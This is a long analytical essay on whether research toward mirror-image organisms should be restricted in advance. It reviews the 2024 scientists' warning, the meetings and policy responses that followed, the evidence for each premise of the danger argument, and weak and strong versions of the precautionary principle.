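# Should research on mirror life be restricted in advance? The precautionary case and the case for open inquiry

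## What mirror life is and how the call to restrict it arose

Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life whose molecules would be mirror images of the molecules in every known organism. Nobody has made a mirror organism or found one in nature. Some biologists once hoped to build one, but in December 2024 a group that included several of them argued that nobody should. Since then, scientists, funders and governments have disagreed over how far a restriction should reach. It could cover only the creation of a mirror organism, or also some of the research that would make one easier to build. Critics worry that it will end up hampering a whole field of chemistry that already contributes to medicine.

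### Mirror molecules and mirror organisms

Chirality is the handedness of a molecule. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, and no amount of turning makes one coincide with the other. Louis Pasteur noticed this in 1847 in crystals of compounds called tartrates and demonstrated it to his professor the following year, according to the Institut Pasteur in Paris. The two forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, and on their own they behave alike. They behave differently when they interact with another handed molecule, just as a left glove fits a left hand but not a right one.

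Living things nearly always build their proteins, the molecules that do most of a cell's work, from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. Speakers at a 2025 workshop pointed out that right-handed amino acids also occur in nature, according to the proceedings, the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

A mirror molecule has the opposite handedness to the version living things normally use. Chemists already make many of them, and some are used in drugs because the body's enzymes mostly fail to break them down. A mirror organism would consist entirely of such molecules and would reproduce. The dispute depends on reproduction, because a spilled mirror protein cannot multiply, but a mirror bacterium that escaped and survived outside could. The amount that escaped would then not indicate how much there would be a year later. People who fear mirror life also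 worry that the defences of natural organisms might fail to recognise it, but this could cause an epidemic only if the organism reproduced.

In January 2025 the UK's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, chaired a roundtable on mirror life. According to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), participants asked above all for a clear distinction between mirror components and anything capable of replicating itself, and remarked that people sometimes use "mirror life" for both. They added that a ban on all research into components could end useful work on drugs and materials.

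### How far off a mirror organism is

Glickstein and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published in November 2026 by RAND, a US policy research institute, that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next ten to thirty years. A good deal of other writing on the subject gives the same range, but it is probably one estimate repeated rather than several that agree. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, a feature in the Royal Society of Biology's magazine, took it from the technical report that accompanied the 2024 warning, and Matthew Nicotra, who co-wrote the RAND guide, had signed that warning.

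Other estimates are longer. The UK roundtable found some consensus that mirror organisms were at least decades away, though its members did not rule out a breakthrough that would speed up the work. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks such organisms are far beyond present science. The technical report estimated that success within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which ran for about thirteen years and cost nearly $3.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress. The briefing also mentions that advances in artificial intelligence may lower some of the hurdles.

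The range is wide, as one would expect from expert guesses about the pace of several fields at once. Nobody in the debate thinks any laboratory could make a mirror organism today, and nobody appears to be trying. A team writing for Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had a long-term goal of creating mirror life, which is good evidence about open projects but weaker evidence about secret ones.

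### From enthusiasm to alarm

In 1992, long before anyone tried to make a mirror organism, a research team announced the first mirror protein. Chemists at Purdue University responded in Science that mirror organisms would resist attack from normal life. Ireland quotes their advice that anyone hoping to make life "consider these matters in detail before getting started". Few people took up the warning. Proteins were a very long way from organisms, and the argument seemed purely theoretical.

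By 2018 a few synthetic biologists had started to think about building a mirror cell, as some of them recounted in The Scientist's first-person account *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reconstructs a four-day meeting in February 2019 at a conference centre in Northern Virginia, where some thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists chose daring ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who attended. Glass also recalled that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease was there.

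The National Science Foundation (2019) then gave the University of California San Diego $2,814,014 for work from September 2019 to August 2023, and a companion award to Yale brought the total to nearly $4 million. The stated aim was "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Public funders in China, Germany and the European Union supported related projects, some of which aimed at mirror molecules rather than organisms.

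The workshop participants wanted to build mirror microbes to learn how cells work and perhaps how life began, and they thought the microbes might produce mirror drugs. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who studies the origin of life, said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that better chemical synthesis had since made the microbes unnecessary for producing drugs, which left the attraction of a hard problem: "You learn a lot by trying to do really hard things." The UK roundtable saw a stronger case for industrial use, since chemists still cannot make some promising mirror molecules in quantity.

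Around 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, began compiling research on catastrophic biological risks. In 2019 it started to fund work by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on subjects that included mirror life. Esvelt grew more worried as he read. In February 2022 he explained his concerns about mirror life over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist and infectious-disease specialist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake in his reasoning. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted afterwards found one.

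Through late 2023 and early 2024 this became an organised exercise in which the group invited experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had shared in the 2019 grant, joined in and came to believe the danger was real. She told Ornes that she was embarrassed not to have raised it herself. Glass was not persuaded until early 2024, when Relman and a colleague from Open Philanthropy took him through the arguments and counterarguments. He came away thinking that two decades of his work might be helping to cause a catastrophe.

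These changes of mind deserve some weight, since Adamala and Glass had strong professional reasons to resist the argument. But they were not independent of one another. A small group took the argument from expert to expert, and a funder already concerned about biological catastrophe had paid for part of the early work. Nobody could run the decisive experiment, because it would require a mirror organism. The experts reported that they could not find a flaw in the argument, which is weaker evidence than a successful experimental test would be.

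### What the 2024 authors asked for

In December 2024 the group published its conclusions in Science, together with a 299-page technical report. The 38 authors came from ten countries. Two were Nobel laureates, and several had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) admitted that their analysis was uncertain and that most of them had begun as sceptics. Their central recommendation was that mirror organisms, including those with built-in safeguards, should not be created "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers".

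"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" therefore recommended that governments and institutions not permit research aimed at creating a mirror bacterium, and that funders declare they would not pay for it. It also called for steps to prevent the production of certain components that would come late in the process of making one, and asked policymakers to consider monitoring some purchases. It recommended no new restrictions on work on mirror molecules without this goal, and supported continuing much of the research on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness. It also suggested open, international studies of the risk that would not involve making a mirror organism or its key precursors.

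The Congressional Research Service called the proposal a moratorium, although the article does not use the word. The description fits because a moratorium, unlike a ban, has conditions under which it may end, and the article names one. It does not specify what evidence would count as compelling or who would judge it. Alta Charo, a scholar of law and bioethics who helped lead a National Academies study of human genome editing, told the 2025 workshop that a moratorium without criteria for a decision is a veiled call for prohibition. She was speaking of a 2015 statement on gene editing, but a milder version of her complaint could be made about the 2024 article.

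### The meetings of 2025 and after

The Science article had called for a wider discussion, and one soon followed. In February 2025 a summit in Monterey, California, marked fifty years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on rules for early genetic engineering. Participants drafted short public statements, each of which needed endorsement from only a tenth of the attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The statement on mirror life opposed creating it "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". This is slightly stricter than the Science article. Evidence that a mirror organism would be about as dangerous as an ordinary serious pathogen might satisfy someone worried about "extraordinary dangers", but it would hardly rule out "severe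 risks".

The first international conference on mirror life took place at the Institut Pasteur on 12 and 13 June 2025. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists, officials and funders took part in the second day's workshops. They concluded that, on current knowledge, mirror life poses unprecedented risks whatever its potential benefits, and that nobody should create it. They also urged funders to reject projects that aim to create it.

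On 17 and 18 September, the laboratory of Yizhi Cai, one of the 38 authors, hosted a conference in Manchester with sessions on synthetic cells and synthetic genomes. A separate technical workshop in the city dealt with precursor technologies, according to slides from the National Academies. The National Academies then held a two-day workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 September. By design, it produced no joint conclusion, and the speakers' views differed. Karl Thompson thought that significant evidence for judging the threat was missing. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. James Smith wanted clear technical milestones at which work would stop while people weighed the evidence.

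Smith leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that members of the 2024 group founded to continue the discussion. The fund organised the Paris conference with the Institut Pasteur and asked the National Academies to hold the Washington workshop. Its role does not discredit either event, and sceptics spoke in Washington, but agreement at these meetings partly reflects who called them.

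UNESCO's bioethics committee has since recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has announced that it will not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. In March 2026 the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing. Since July 2026 US policy has classified creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research.

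### Three questions in one

Much of the debate about "restricting mirror life" mixes three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether anyone should create a mirror organism. The second is whether to restrict enabling research, which does not create mirror life but would make it easier to create. The third is whether to restrict all of mirror biology, meaning all research on mirror molecules and the systems made from them, most of which does not aim to create an organism.

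There is little open disagreement about whether to create mirror life, and much of what looks like disagreement is about the size of the danger. Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life came at "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, argues in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) that drug-resistant pathogens are likely to be far worse. Neither man proposed building a mirror organism in those interviews. The Institut Pasteur does mention a handful of scientists who have suggested practical experiments with mirror organisms to help people prepare for them. Relman replies that such an experiment would turn a hypothetical danger into a real one.

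People who share the same fear of mirror life disagree about research that could help create it. Some components would make mirror drugs more efficient to produce but would also bring a mirror organism closer. Adamala sees one such component as a natural place to stop, whereas Zhu thinks it is worth developing and still far from anything alive. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would prefer that nobody made it, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell.

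Hardly anyone proposes restricting all of mirror biology. But in September 2025, Zhu published a commentary in Nature whose title asked whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should be stopped, as the blog post *Mirror Life* (2025) noted. The commentary appears to respond to a recommendation that the Science article had expressly declined to make. Still, the concern is reasonable, because restrictions can reach further than their drafters intended. Charo reminded the Washington workshop that early bans on human cloning often defined cloning so badly that they covered purely laboratory work, and that bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s often covered embryo research too.

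The same confusion of terms has already occurred with mirror life. The Congressional Research Service's briefing gave drug development as a purpose of "mirror life" research and then described the advantages of mirrored drug molecules, which can be made without a mirror organism. A member of Congress who relied on it could easily conclude that stopping mirror life means giving up the drugs. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, urged the Washington workshop to keep the terms apart because he had seen a similar confusion during the covid-19 pandemic. He said that in public arguments about gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities, people stopped distinguishing the few experiments that raise security concerns from the many that biologists use to study how organisms work.

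## How strong the evidence of danger is

Nobody has watched a mirror organism infect an animal or spread through a pond, because none exists. The case for danger is an inference from what biologists know about ordinary life and about mirror molecules, and some of its steps have much better support than others. Put as numbered premises, it runs like this:

1. A mirror bacterium that got out of a laboratory could survive and multiply.
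2. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would mostly fail to control it.
3. The immune systems of people, animals and plants would largely miss it.
4. Once it had spread, nobody could recall it.

If all four are true, a single escape could do damage that nobody could stop. After hosting a discussion of the subject, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, described the possible harm to people, animals, crops and ecosystems as "broad, irreversible, and concurrent". It added that scientists have a duty to be open about the limits of what they know.

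Mirror bacteria could be dangerous even if one of the argument's four premises is false. If immune systems could cope with a mirror bacterium, it might still invade soil and water and do harm there. If predators could eat it, it might still endanger anyone it infected, though it would have more trouble building up outdoors. The exception is the premise that it would survive, since the other three hardly matter if it would die.

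### What kind of support each premise has

The survival premise combines established biology with extrapolation. A mirror bacterium could not use most of the food in nature that has a handedness, but some nutrients have none. Cooper and Sweere (2026) write in *Microbial Primer*, in the most recent full statement of the case for concern, that biologists have shown ordinary bacteria can live on such nutrients, which occur in many environments. Vaughn Cooper is a microbiologist at the University of Pittsburgh who worked on the 2024 technical report, and Jolien Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The extrapolation is from ordinary bacteria living in a flask to mirror bacteria living in a field. Cooper and Sweere accept that the first mirror microbes would probably be too fragile to live outside carefully controlled conditions, but they do not expect this to remain true.

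Many of the scientists who issued the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria had first assumed the bacteria would starve outside a laboratory, John Glass told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Yasmine Belkaid, an immunologist who heads the Institut Pasteur and signed the warning, counted the discovery that they might not starve among the biggest results of the work, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025).

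The evidence that mirror bacteria would escape their predators is strongest for viruses. A virus multiplies by getting a cell to read its genes, and a mirror cell could not read the genes of an ordinary virus. That follows from established biology, and Jack Szostak told Harvard Magazine that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" of it. He was more cautious about the single-celled organisms that eat bacteria, which he thought would "likely" fail too. The evidence about these organisms comes from experiments on mirror molecules, which ordinary enzymes mostly cannot digest. Whether a predator would get any nourishment from a whole mirror cell, or learn to, is an open question. Cooper and Kevin Esvelt, who both contributed to the technical report, were among those who raised it at the 2025 workshop, according to the National Academies.

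The immune premise has the most varied support. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and most of the shapes they check have a handedness. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online essay explaining the warning to general readers, mentions experimental evidence that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger certain immune responses. Cooper and Sweere add an analogy with people born without one part of their immune system. In two such conditions, at least 40 per cent of patients die despite aggressive treatment, and a mirror bacterium would probably impair more of the immune system than either condition does. They call the analogies imperfect because these patients face pathogens that have evolved to infect people, and a mirror bacterium would have no such adaptations.

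Some immune defences do not depend on handedness. Neha Kamat, a biomedical engineer, told the Washington workshop that these would still work against mirror life but might be slower, according to slides from the National Academies. The working defences could partly make up for the impaired ones if they operate side by side, but a single failure could disable the rest if each defence depends on the one before. Cooper and Sweere describe both possibilities and do not claim to know which is right. Adding up results on single molecules cannot settle the question, so the immune premise is harder to test than it looks.

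The last premise, that nobody could recall a mirror bacterium after its release, rests mainly on analogy with invasive species and with microbes in general. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and it had no host other than humans, so its eradication gives little reason to think that people could remove a bacterium living in soil and seawater. In one experiment, researchers could still detect a strand of mirror DNA in pond water after a year, whereas an ordinary strand lasted a day. This shows that the molecule is durable, but a living cell must also withstand drying and temperature changes, and handedness barely affects its ability to do so. The premise seems strong if a mirror bacterium has already established itself somewhere. Cooper and Sweere expect that many arrivals in a new place would fail, but that any that succeeded would be nearly impossible to remove.

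### Would a mirror bacterium lose the competition?

Andrew Ellington's main objection is to the premise that mirror bacteria would survive. He told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium "would be at a gross competitive disadvantage and isn't going to survive well". Natural bacteria can eat nearly everything in nature, while a mirror bacterium would be limited to the nutrients it could use and would have to compete for those.

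Douglas Cameron added at the Washington workshop that some substances cells produce are harmful in their opposite-handed form, so ordinary surroundings might poison a mirror cell as well as underfeed it. Lynn Rothschild and Nicholas Adams warned of survivorship bias. Biologists know how organisms fare in the wild from those that exist, but the fossil record has plenty of others that failed. An estimate based on successful bacteria may therefore overstate the prospects of an untried one.

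Cooper and Sweere concede that a shortage of usable food would very likely slow growth and put mirror bacteria at a disadvantage against ordinary ones. On poisoning, they say that the little research available suggests harm only at concentrations higher than those found in nature, and that the matter deserves more study. But they argue that a population increases when births exceed deaths, so a slow-growing bacterium with almost no enemies could still increase where a faster one that is constantly eaten only holds steady.

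That reply is good but conditional. It lists competition from other microbes among the causes of death that would remain, and its claim is that a mirror bacterium would spread "where that condition is met", meaning where births still outpaced deaths. Ellington doubts that such places exist. But his position is harder to defend, because he has to be right about nearly every environment, including the inside of a living body, while Cooper and Sweere need to be right about only some. A bacterium that did badly in most places could still cause lasting harm in the few that suited it. However, one confined to a few odd habitats would cause a much smaller catastrophe than the one described in the 2024 warning.

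### Would immune systems really miss it?

The other main biological objection concerns glycans, the chains of sugars that coat cells and help immune systems distinguish the body's own cells from foreign ones. Proteins and DNA in nature have a nearly uniform handedness, but glycans do not. Ratmir Derda, a chemist at the University of Alberta, points out in *Cross-Chiral Recognition between Proteins and Glycans* (2025) that mirror forms of sugars are abundant in living things. Immune systems already encounter sugars of both kinds, some of them on pathogens. Zhu (2025) concluded in the Nature commentary that a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins or mirror DNA do on their own.

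The case for concern relies on the inference that if isolated mirror proteins slip past the immune system, a cell made of them would too. The objection undermines this inference because a cell has a sugar coat and an isolated protein may not. The organisers of the warning took the point seriously enough to support a conference on the biology of glycans in 2025. Ireland judged the evidence that mirror microbes could evade immune defences "less certain" than simulations of how antibiotics would fare against them, and mentioned glycans as a reason.

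David Perrin objected more broadly that the Science article exaggerated the danger, AAI reported, though he found the technical report behind it more reasoned. He wanted a fuller discussion of what the immune system can do, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, and the many drugs available. The authors have answered some of this. They agree that the specialised tools pathogens use to attach to and invade tissue would probably fail in mirror form, but argue that a microbe could do harm simply by growing unchecked. They accept that treating individual patients may be feasible, but doubt that anyone could provide treatment on the scale of a global outbreak, let alone for wild plants and animals.

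Perrin's distinction between the article and the report is fair. A short article in *Science* has room for the conclusion but little for the doubts, and most readers, including most policymakers, will have read only the article or news stories about it. At a 2026 panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Swiss foundation concerned with future technologies, also observed that public accounts of mirror biology tend to go beyond the science, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

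Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, began with much the same doubt as Perrin. Mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape, and he wondered why a mirror shape should be different. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that he changed his mind after looking at the earlier steps, in which the body detects an invader and starts to respond, because they depend more heavily on handedness. At a meeting of immunologists in April 2026, Wang (2026), in *Beyond the immune system countermeasures for mirror life*, has since described preliminary work in which mice made antibodies against mirror peptides, which are short chains of mirror amino acids, especially when the researchers added a substance that boosts immune responses. The result fits both views. It confirms that antibodies can recognise mirror molecules, but the stronger response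 with a booster is what one would expect if early detection is weak, and nobody has shown that the antibodies would protect an animal.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Some sceptics think that arguing premise by premise is premature. Ellington said in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that so much is unknown that "it's very difficult for us to do risk assessment". Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, similarly said in an interview for Cara (2026), *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable, competitive or stable outside very controlled conditions. Another expert in the same article took the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody has come close to making mirror life. That is a reason to think the danger is distant, but it has no bearing on how bad it would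 be.

Esvelt disagrees. He says that the main uncertainties are about which mirror bacterium would be worst, not whether mirror life is dangerous, and that nobody has taken "a meaningful swing" at the hypothesis that it could destroy everything. This seems too strong, since participants at the Washington workshop listed questions that included whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments at all. But a danger that is hard to assess is not necessarily small, and Ellington, who wants the subject studied further, does not claim otherwise.

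Risk, in the strict sense, covers situations where people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as a car insurer roughly does. Under uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but have no reliable probabilities. Under ignorance, they cannot list all the outcomes. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921, and later writers on technology added ignorance.

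None of the premises is a matter of risk in this sense. The closest thing to a known frequency is for the step before them, the escape itself. One study counted roughly 70 cases between 1975 and 2016 in which human action exposed people to dangerous pathogens, mostly by accident, but Cooper and Sweere think the real number is probably higher. Michael Imperiale told the Washington workshop that estimates of how often laboratory accidents might start a pandemic have wide error bars, partly because nobody can know whether laboratories reported every accident. These figures are all for pathogens that already exist. Imperiale thought it difficult or impossible to put numbers on either the risks or the benefits of mirror biology.

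Mirror organisms would almost certainly resist ordinary viruses. It is uncertain how other predators would fare against them and whether they would survive outside a laboratory. They could die quickly, survive in a few pockets or spread widely, and the evidence does not show how likely each outcome is. The immune response to them could range from nearly normal to almost none, and the likelihood of each outcome is again unknown. New evidence could shift opinion most on the immune response, because immunologists can study parts of it directly.

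The recall premise has two parts. It is nearly certain that nobody could remove an established mirror bacterium, but little is known about what it would do to the living world over decades. Cooper and Sweere write that it could displace microbes that ecosystems need to recycle nutrients, and that the consequences could be severe. Nobody can say which species would disappear or what would follow.

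Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist. By one estimate, 99 per cent of microbes will not grow in a laboratory with current methods, and some of these might need food of the opposite handedness. If so, other organisms may have been coping with mirror life all along, and the danger would be smaller than it seems. Zhu also finds the idea intriguing, but Imperiale and Casadevall stress that there is no evidence for it, and most scientists think that mirror life does not exist on Earth. Finding natural mirror microbes would be reassuring, but it would not prove that laboratory-made ones were safe, because the two might differ.

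Under these classifications, anyone who multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would cause is guessing the probability and, in the worst cases, the harm as well. Much of the argument over policy is therefore about rules for acting without probabilities, such as the precautionary principle.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers want better evidence before they restrict mirror life research, but the experiment that would settle the matter is to make a mirror organism and see what happens, which a restriction would prevent. Fady, Winthrope and colleagues examined this difficulty for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* (January 2026). SBS's *'Existential threat': The 'mirror life' risk fuelling doomsday fears*, an Australian news report, mentions experts who think that many of the risks may only become clear if someone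 creates mirror life.

The dilemma extends beyond that one experiment. Fady and colleagues argue that many apparent gaps in knowledge are really technical barriers, so a research programme that filled every gap would remove some of the obstacles to making mirror life. A reassuring result about one component might also lead people to relax about the whole organism. The think tank proposes a framework for distinguishing between research that helps people prepare for the danger and research that brings it closer, and lists questions that seem safe to pursue.

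In principle, scientists can safely study how ordinary living things respond to mirror molecules, since a molecule cannot reproduce. Fady most wants to know whether immune systems detect mirror molecules, and how strongly they respond. "It shouldn't be hard to check," he told Ireland. Scientists can also study how much of what normally limits bacterial populations depends on handedness. On the survival premise, Cooper and Sweere point out that an ordinary organism in mirror surroundings faces much the same problem as a mirror organism in ordinary ones, so researchers can learn about the second from the first without making a living mirror organism. Research on how to build or improve a mirror organism is not safe in the same way, even when its only purpose is to estimate the danger.

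Tests on parts of a mirror cell can change opinion but may not settle the dispute, because they can mislead in either direction. An immune system that missed a mirror protein might still detect a whole cell, as Zhu suggests, and one that made antibodies to a mirror peptide might still fail to stop a living infection, which is the doubt about the mouse results. The results would be worth much only if they agreed across several parts and came from people on different sides of the argument. Both sides could agree to seek such results. Szostak wants better experimental evidence about whether the risks are as severe as he fears, and James Wagstaff, who took part in the warning from the start, asked the Washington workshop for a research agenda that would reduce disagreement among experts.

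Fady says the results could show that the risk "is, or isn't, as high as we thought". That is the right attitude, but it is hard to maintain. If researchers took a weak immune response as confirming the danger and dismissed a strong one as false security, no result could reassure anyone. They could avoid this by saying beforehand which results would make them less worried.

### How much the experts' agreement is worth

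Without a decisive experiment, policymakers must rely on expert judgement. Some signatories who were giving up their own projects described themselves in The Scientist as "passionate defenders" of research with as few limits as possible. Their change of mind is good evidence that they are sincere but weaker evidence that they are right. Adamala and Glass are experts on building cells, but the four premises are about ecology and immunity. On those subjects, the judgement of Hand, Cooper and Belkaid should count for more, although none of them had a mirror-cell project to give up.

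The reversal in expert opinion is another reason for caution. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) describes an earlier view that mirror bacteria would be a safe testing ground because they could not interact properly with natural life. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the Harvard geneticist George Church promoted a similar idea in *Regenesis*, a book he wrote with Ed Regis. Church later signed the warning. The newer view is that this isolation from natural life is the source of the danger. It is probably better informed, since immunologists helped to form it and seem to have been largely absent from the earlier discussions. Still, expert opinion reversed within about a decade and could do so again.

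Even distinguished experts can be wrong about timing. In spring 2025, Church told Harvard Magazine that the ability to make mirror life was less than a year away, but some eighteen months later nobody can do it yet. Alarm over gene editing has also faded. Alta Charo told the Washington workshop that the US intelligence agencies' worldwide threat assessment listed it as a weapon of mass destruction in 2016, and that later assessments downgraded it and then dropped it.

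Experts outside the original group have mostly supported its warning about mirror organisms. Imperiale and Casadevall, who did not sign it, applied questions they had developed for dangerous pathogen experiments. They concluded that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits, while most mirror molecules pass the test. They also noted that some ordinary bacteria have coats containing mirror amino acids and that animals can make antibodies against them, so mammals would not be "completely defenseless". According to a United Nations University summary, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board rated the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". Germany's central committee on biological safety also recognised the potential risks and supported further discussion.

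These reviewers checked an argument that others had made. Such a check can expose a bad inference, and it is somewhat reassuring that none of them found one bad enough to reject the conclusion. But it adds no new measurements, and the reviewers worked largely from the same technical report. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund also paid for the Washington workshop, according to the National Academies' front matter, and sponsored the session where Wang presented the mouse results. Sceptics have interests too, since Zhu's laboratory could lose money and freedom under a broad restriction.

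Perhaps the most useful fact about the experts is that even the sceptics among them accept that mirror organisms could be dangerous. Zhu writes that the properties that make mirror molecules useful could also make certain mirror organisms harmful, and that prohibiting the creation of anything that could endanger health or the environment should be uncontroversial. Zhu has as strong a reason as anyone to find fault with the four premises, and disputes how soon they will matter and how confident anyone can be in them, but does not dispute that they could be true.

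## The precautionary principle and what it would forbid

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. People with quite different views of mirror life appeal to it. UNESCO's bioethics committee described the global moratorium it recommended as precautionary. In *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), a group of five that includes two synthetic biologists and a philosopher, would rather not have a ban. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Safely Study “Mirror Life”* (2025), they want a "precautionary approach" that would mediate between permission and prohibition. Both uses of the word are legitimate, because versions of the principle differ in how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be and what people must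 then do. These versions would therefore stop very different amounts of research.

### Weak and strong versions

Precaution became a theme of environmental policy in the 1980s. Regulators had often waited for proof that a substance was harmful, as they did with asbestos and lung disease, and by then it was too late to prevent much of the damage. The countries around the North Sea adopted a version of the principle in 1987 to control pollution, according to Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004).

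The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not put off cost-effective measures merely because the science is unsettled, but they do not have to take any particular action. Turner and Hartzell point out that people who take no precautions still comply, as long as they do not give scientific uncertainty as their reason. A government could ignore mirror life because it had more urgent problems and still comply with Principle 15.

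Cass Sunstein, a US legal scholar and the principle's most prominent critic, has called the weak version trivial because everyone already follows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* offers the good reply that opponents of regulation have often cited the lack of conclusive proof as a reason not to act. Something similar could happen with mirror life. Sana Zakaria, who works on emerging technology at RAND Europe, told Ireland that many of the people involved feel it is too early to act, and asked, "But what are the signs it's too early?" Under the weak version, they could not simply answer that nobody has proved the danger. They could still answer that a proposed measure's drawbacks are too great, which is the main complaint against restricting enabling research.

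The standard strong version of the precautionary principle is the Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, however small, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. The statement on mirror life from the 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting likewise puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create a mirror organism.

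Defenders of reversing the burden of proof mean that proponents must meet a set standard of evidence, where previously opponents had to meet one to stop them. Critics sometimes take this to mean that proponents must show with certainty that something is safe, which is impossible. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues that the reversal also affects what people find out. A maker may prefer not to look for problems if the law treats its product as safe until someone shows otherwise, but has a reason to run tests if it must demonstrate safety.

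Arcuri's incentive would have little effect on mirror life research. It depends on somebody wanting the product, and no laboratory appears to be trying to make a mirror organism, so public funders would probably have to pay for both the reassuring and the alarming studies. A bigger difficulty is that the most convincing test would require making the organism. Unless studies of mirror molecules could count as convincing, nobody could ever meet the burden of proof, and a moratorium would become the veiled prohibition that Charo warned about.

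Reversing the burden of proof suits enabling research even less. A chemist who makes a mirror component can show that it does not reproduce and is not poisonous. The danger lies in what somebody else might later do with the method, and no experiment by the chemist could rule that out. Arcuri's other proposal, that the two sides share the burden, seems fairer here. People who want a restriction would have to give some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and people who want to proceed would have to provide information about their work. The 2024 technical report gives evidence of such harm from mirror organisms, but anyone who wants to restrict a particular component would need to make a further case about it.

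### Three parts that every version has

Turner and Hartzell report that the philosopher Neil Manson found a common structure in all these rules. Each has a damage condition, which says what kind of harm triggers it; a knowledge condition, which says how well people must understand the link between the activity and the harm; and a remedy. Changing any one of them produces a different principle. The Rio version applies only to serious or irreversible damage and recommends only cost-effective measures, while the Wingspread version applies to any harm and leaves the remedy almost entirely open.

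Turner and Hartzell complain that "precautionary measures" could mean at least four things. People could abstain from the activity, make the harm less likely, reduce its size, or arrange in advance to repair it. The last two offer little hope once a mirror bacterium has established itself outdoors. That leaves abstaining or making an escape less likely, for instance with built-in safeguards. The 2024 warning recommends abstaining, with or without safeguards.

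Others share their concern about the damage but propose milder remedies. Evans and colleagues want scientists to stop at certain points and decide whether to continue. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes a similar proposal from David Gillum, Arthur Daemmrich and Kathleen Vogel, who organised a workshop on mirror life. Their "evidence gates" are scientific milestones, set in advance, that would trigger a reassessment. Someone could accept every premise about danger and still prefer gates to a moratorium for work that is a long way from an organism. But it is hard to see what evidence at a gate could justify the last step.

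Manson also used his scheme to show how precaution can defeat itself. In what he called the catastrophe principle, the damage is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is mere possibility. He compared this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief might bring eternal punishment. The usual objection to the wager is that a different god might punish people who believe out of prudence. Manson similarly objected that a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. It is conceivable, for example, that mirror microbes already exist in nature, that one of them will some day cause a plague, and that only people who had built mirror bacteria would know how to fight it. A rule based on bare possibilities would then both require and forbid building the organism.

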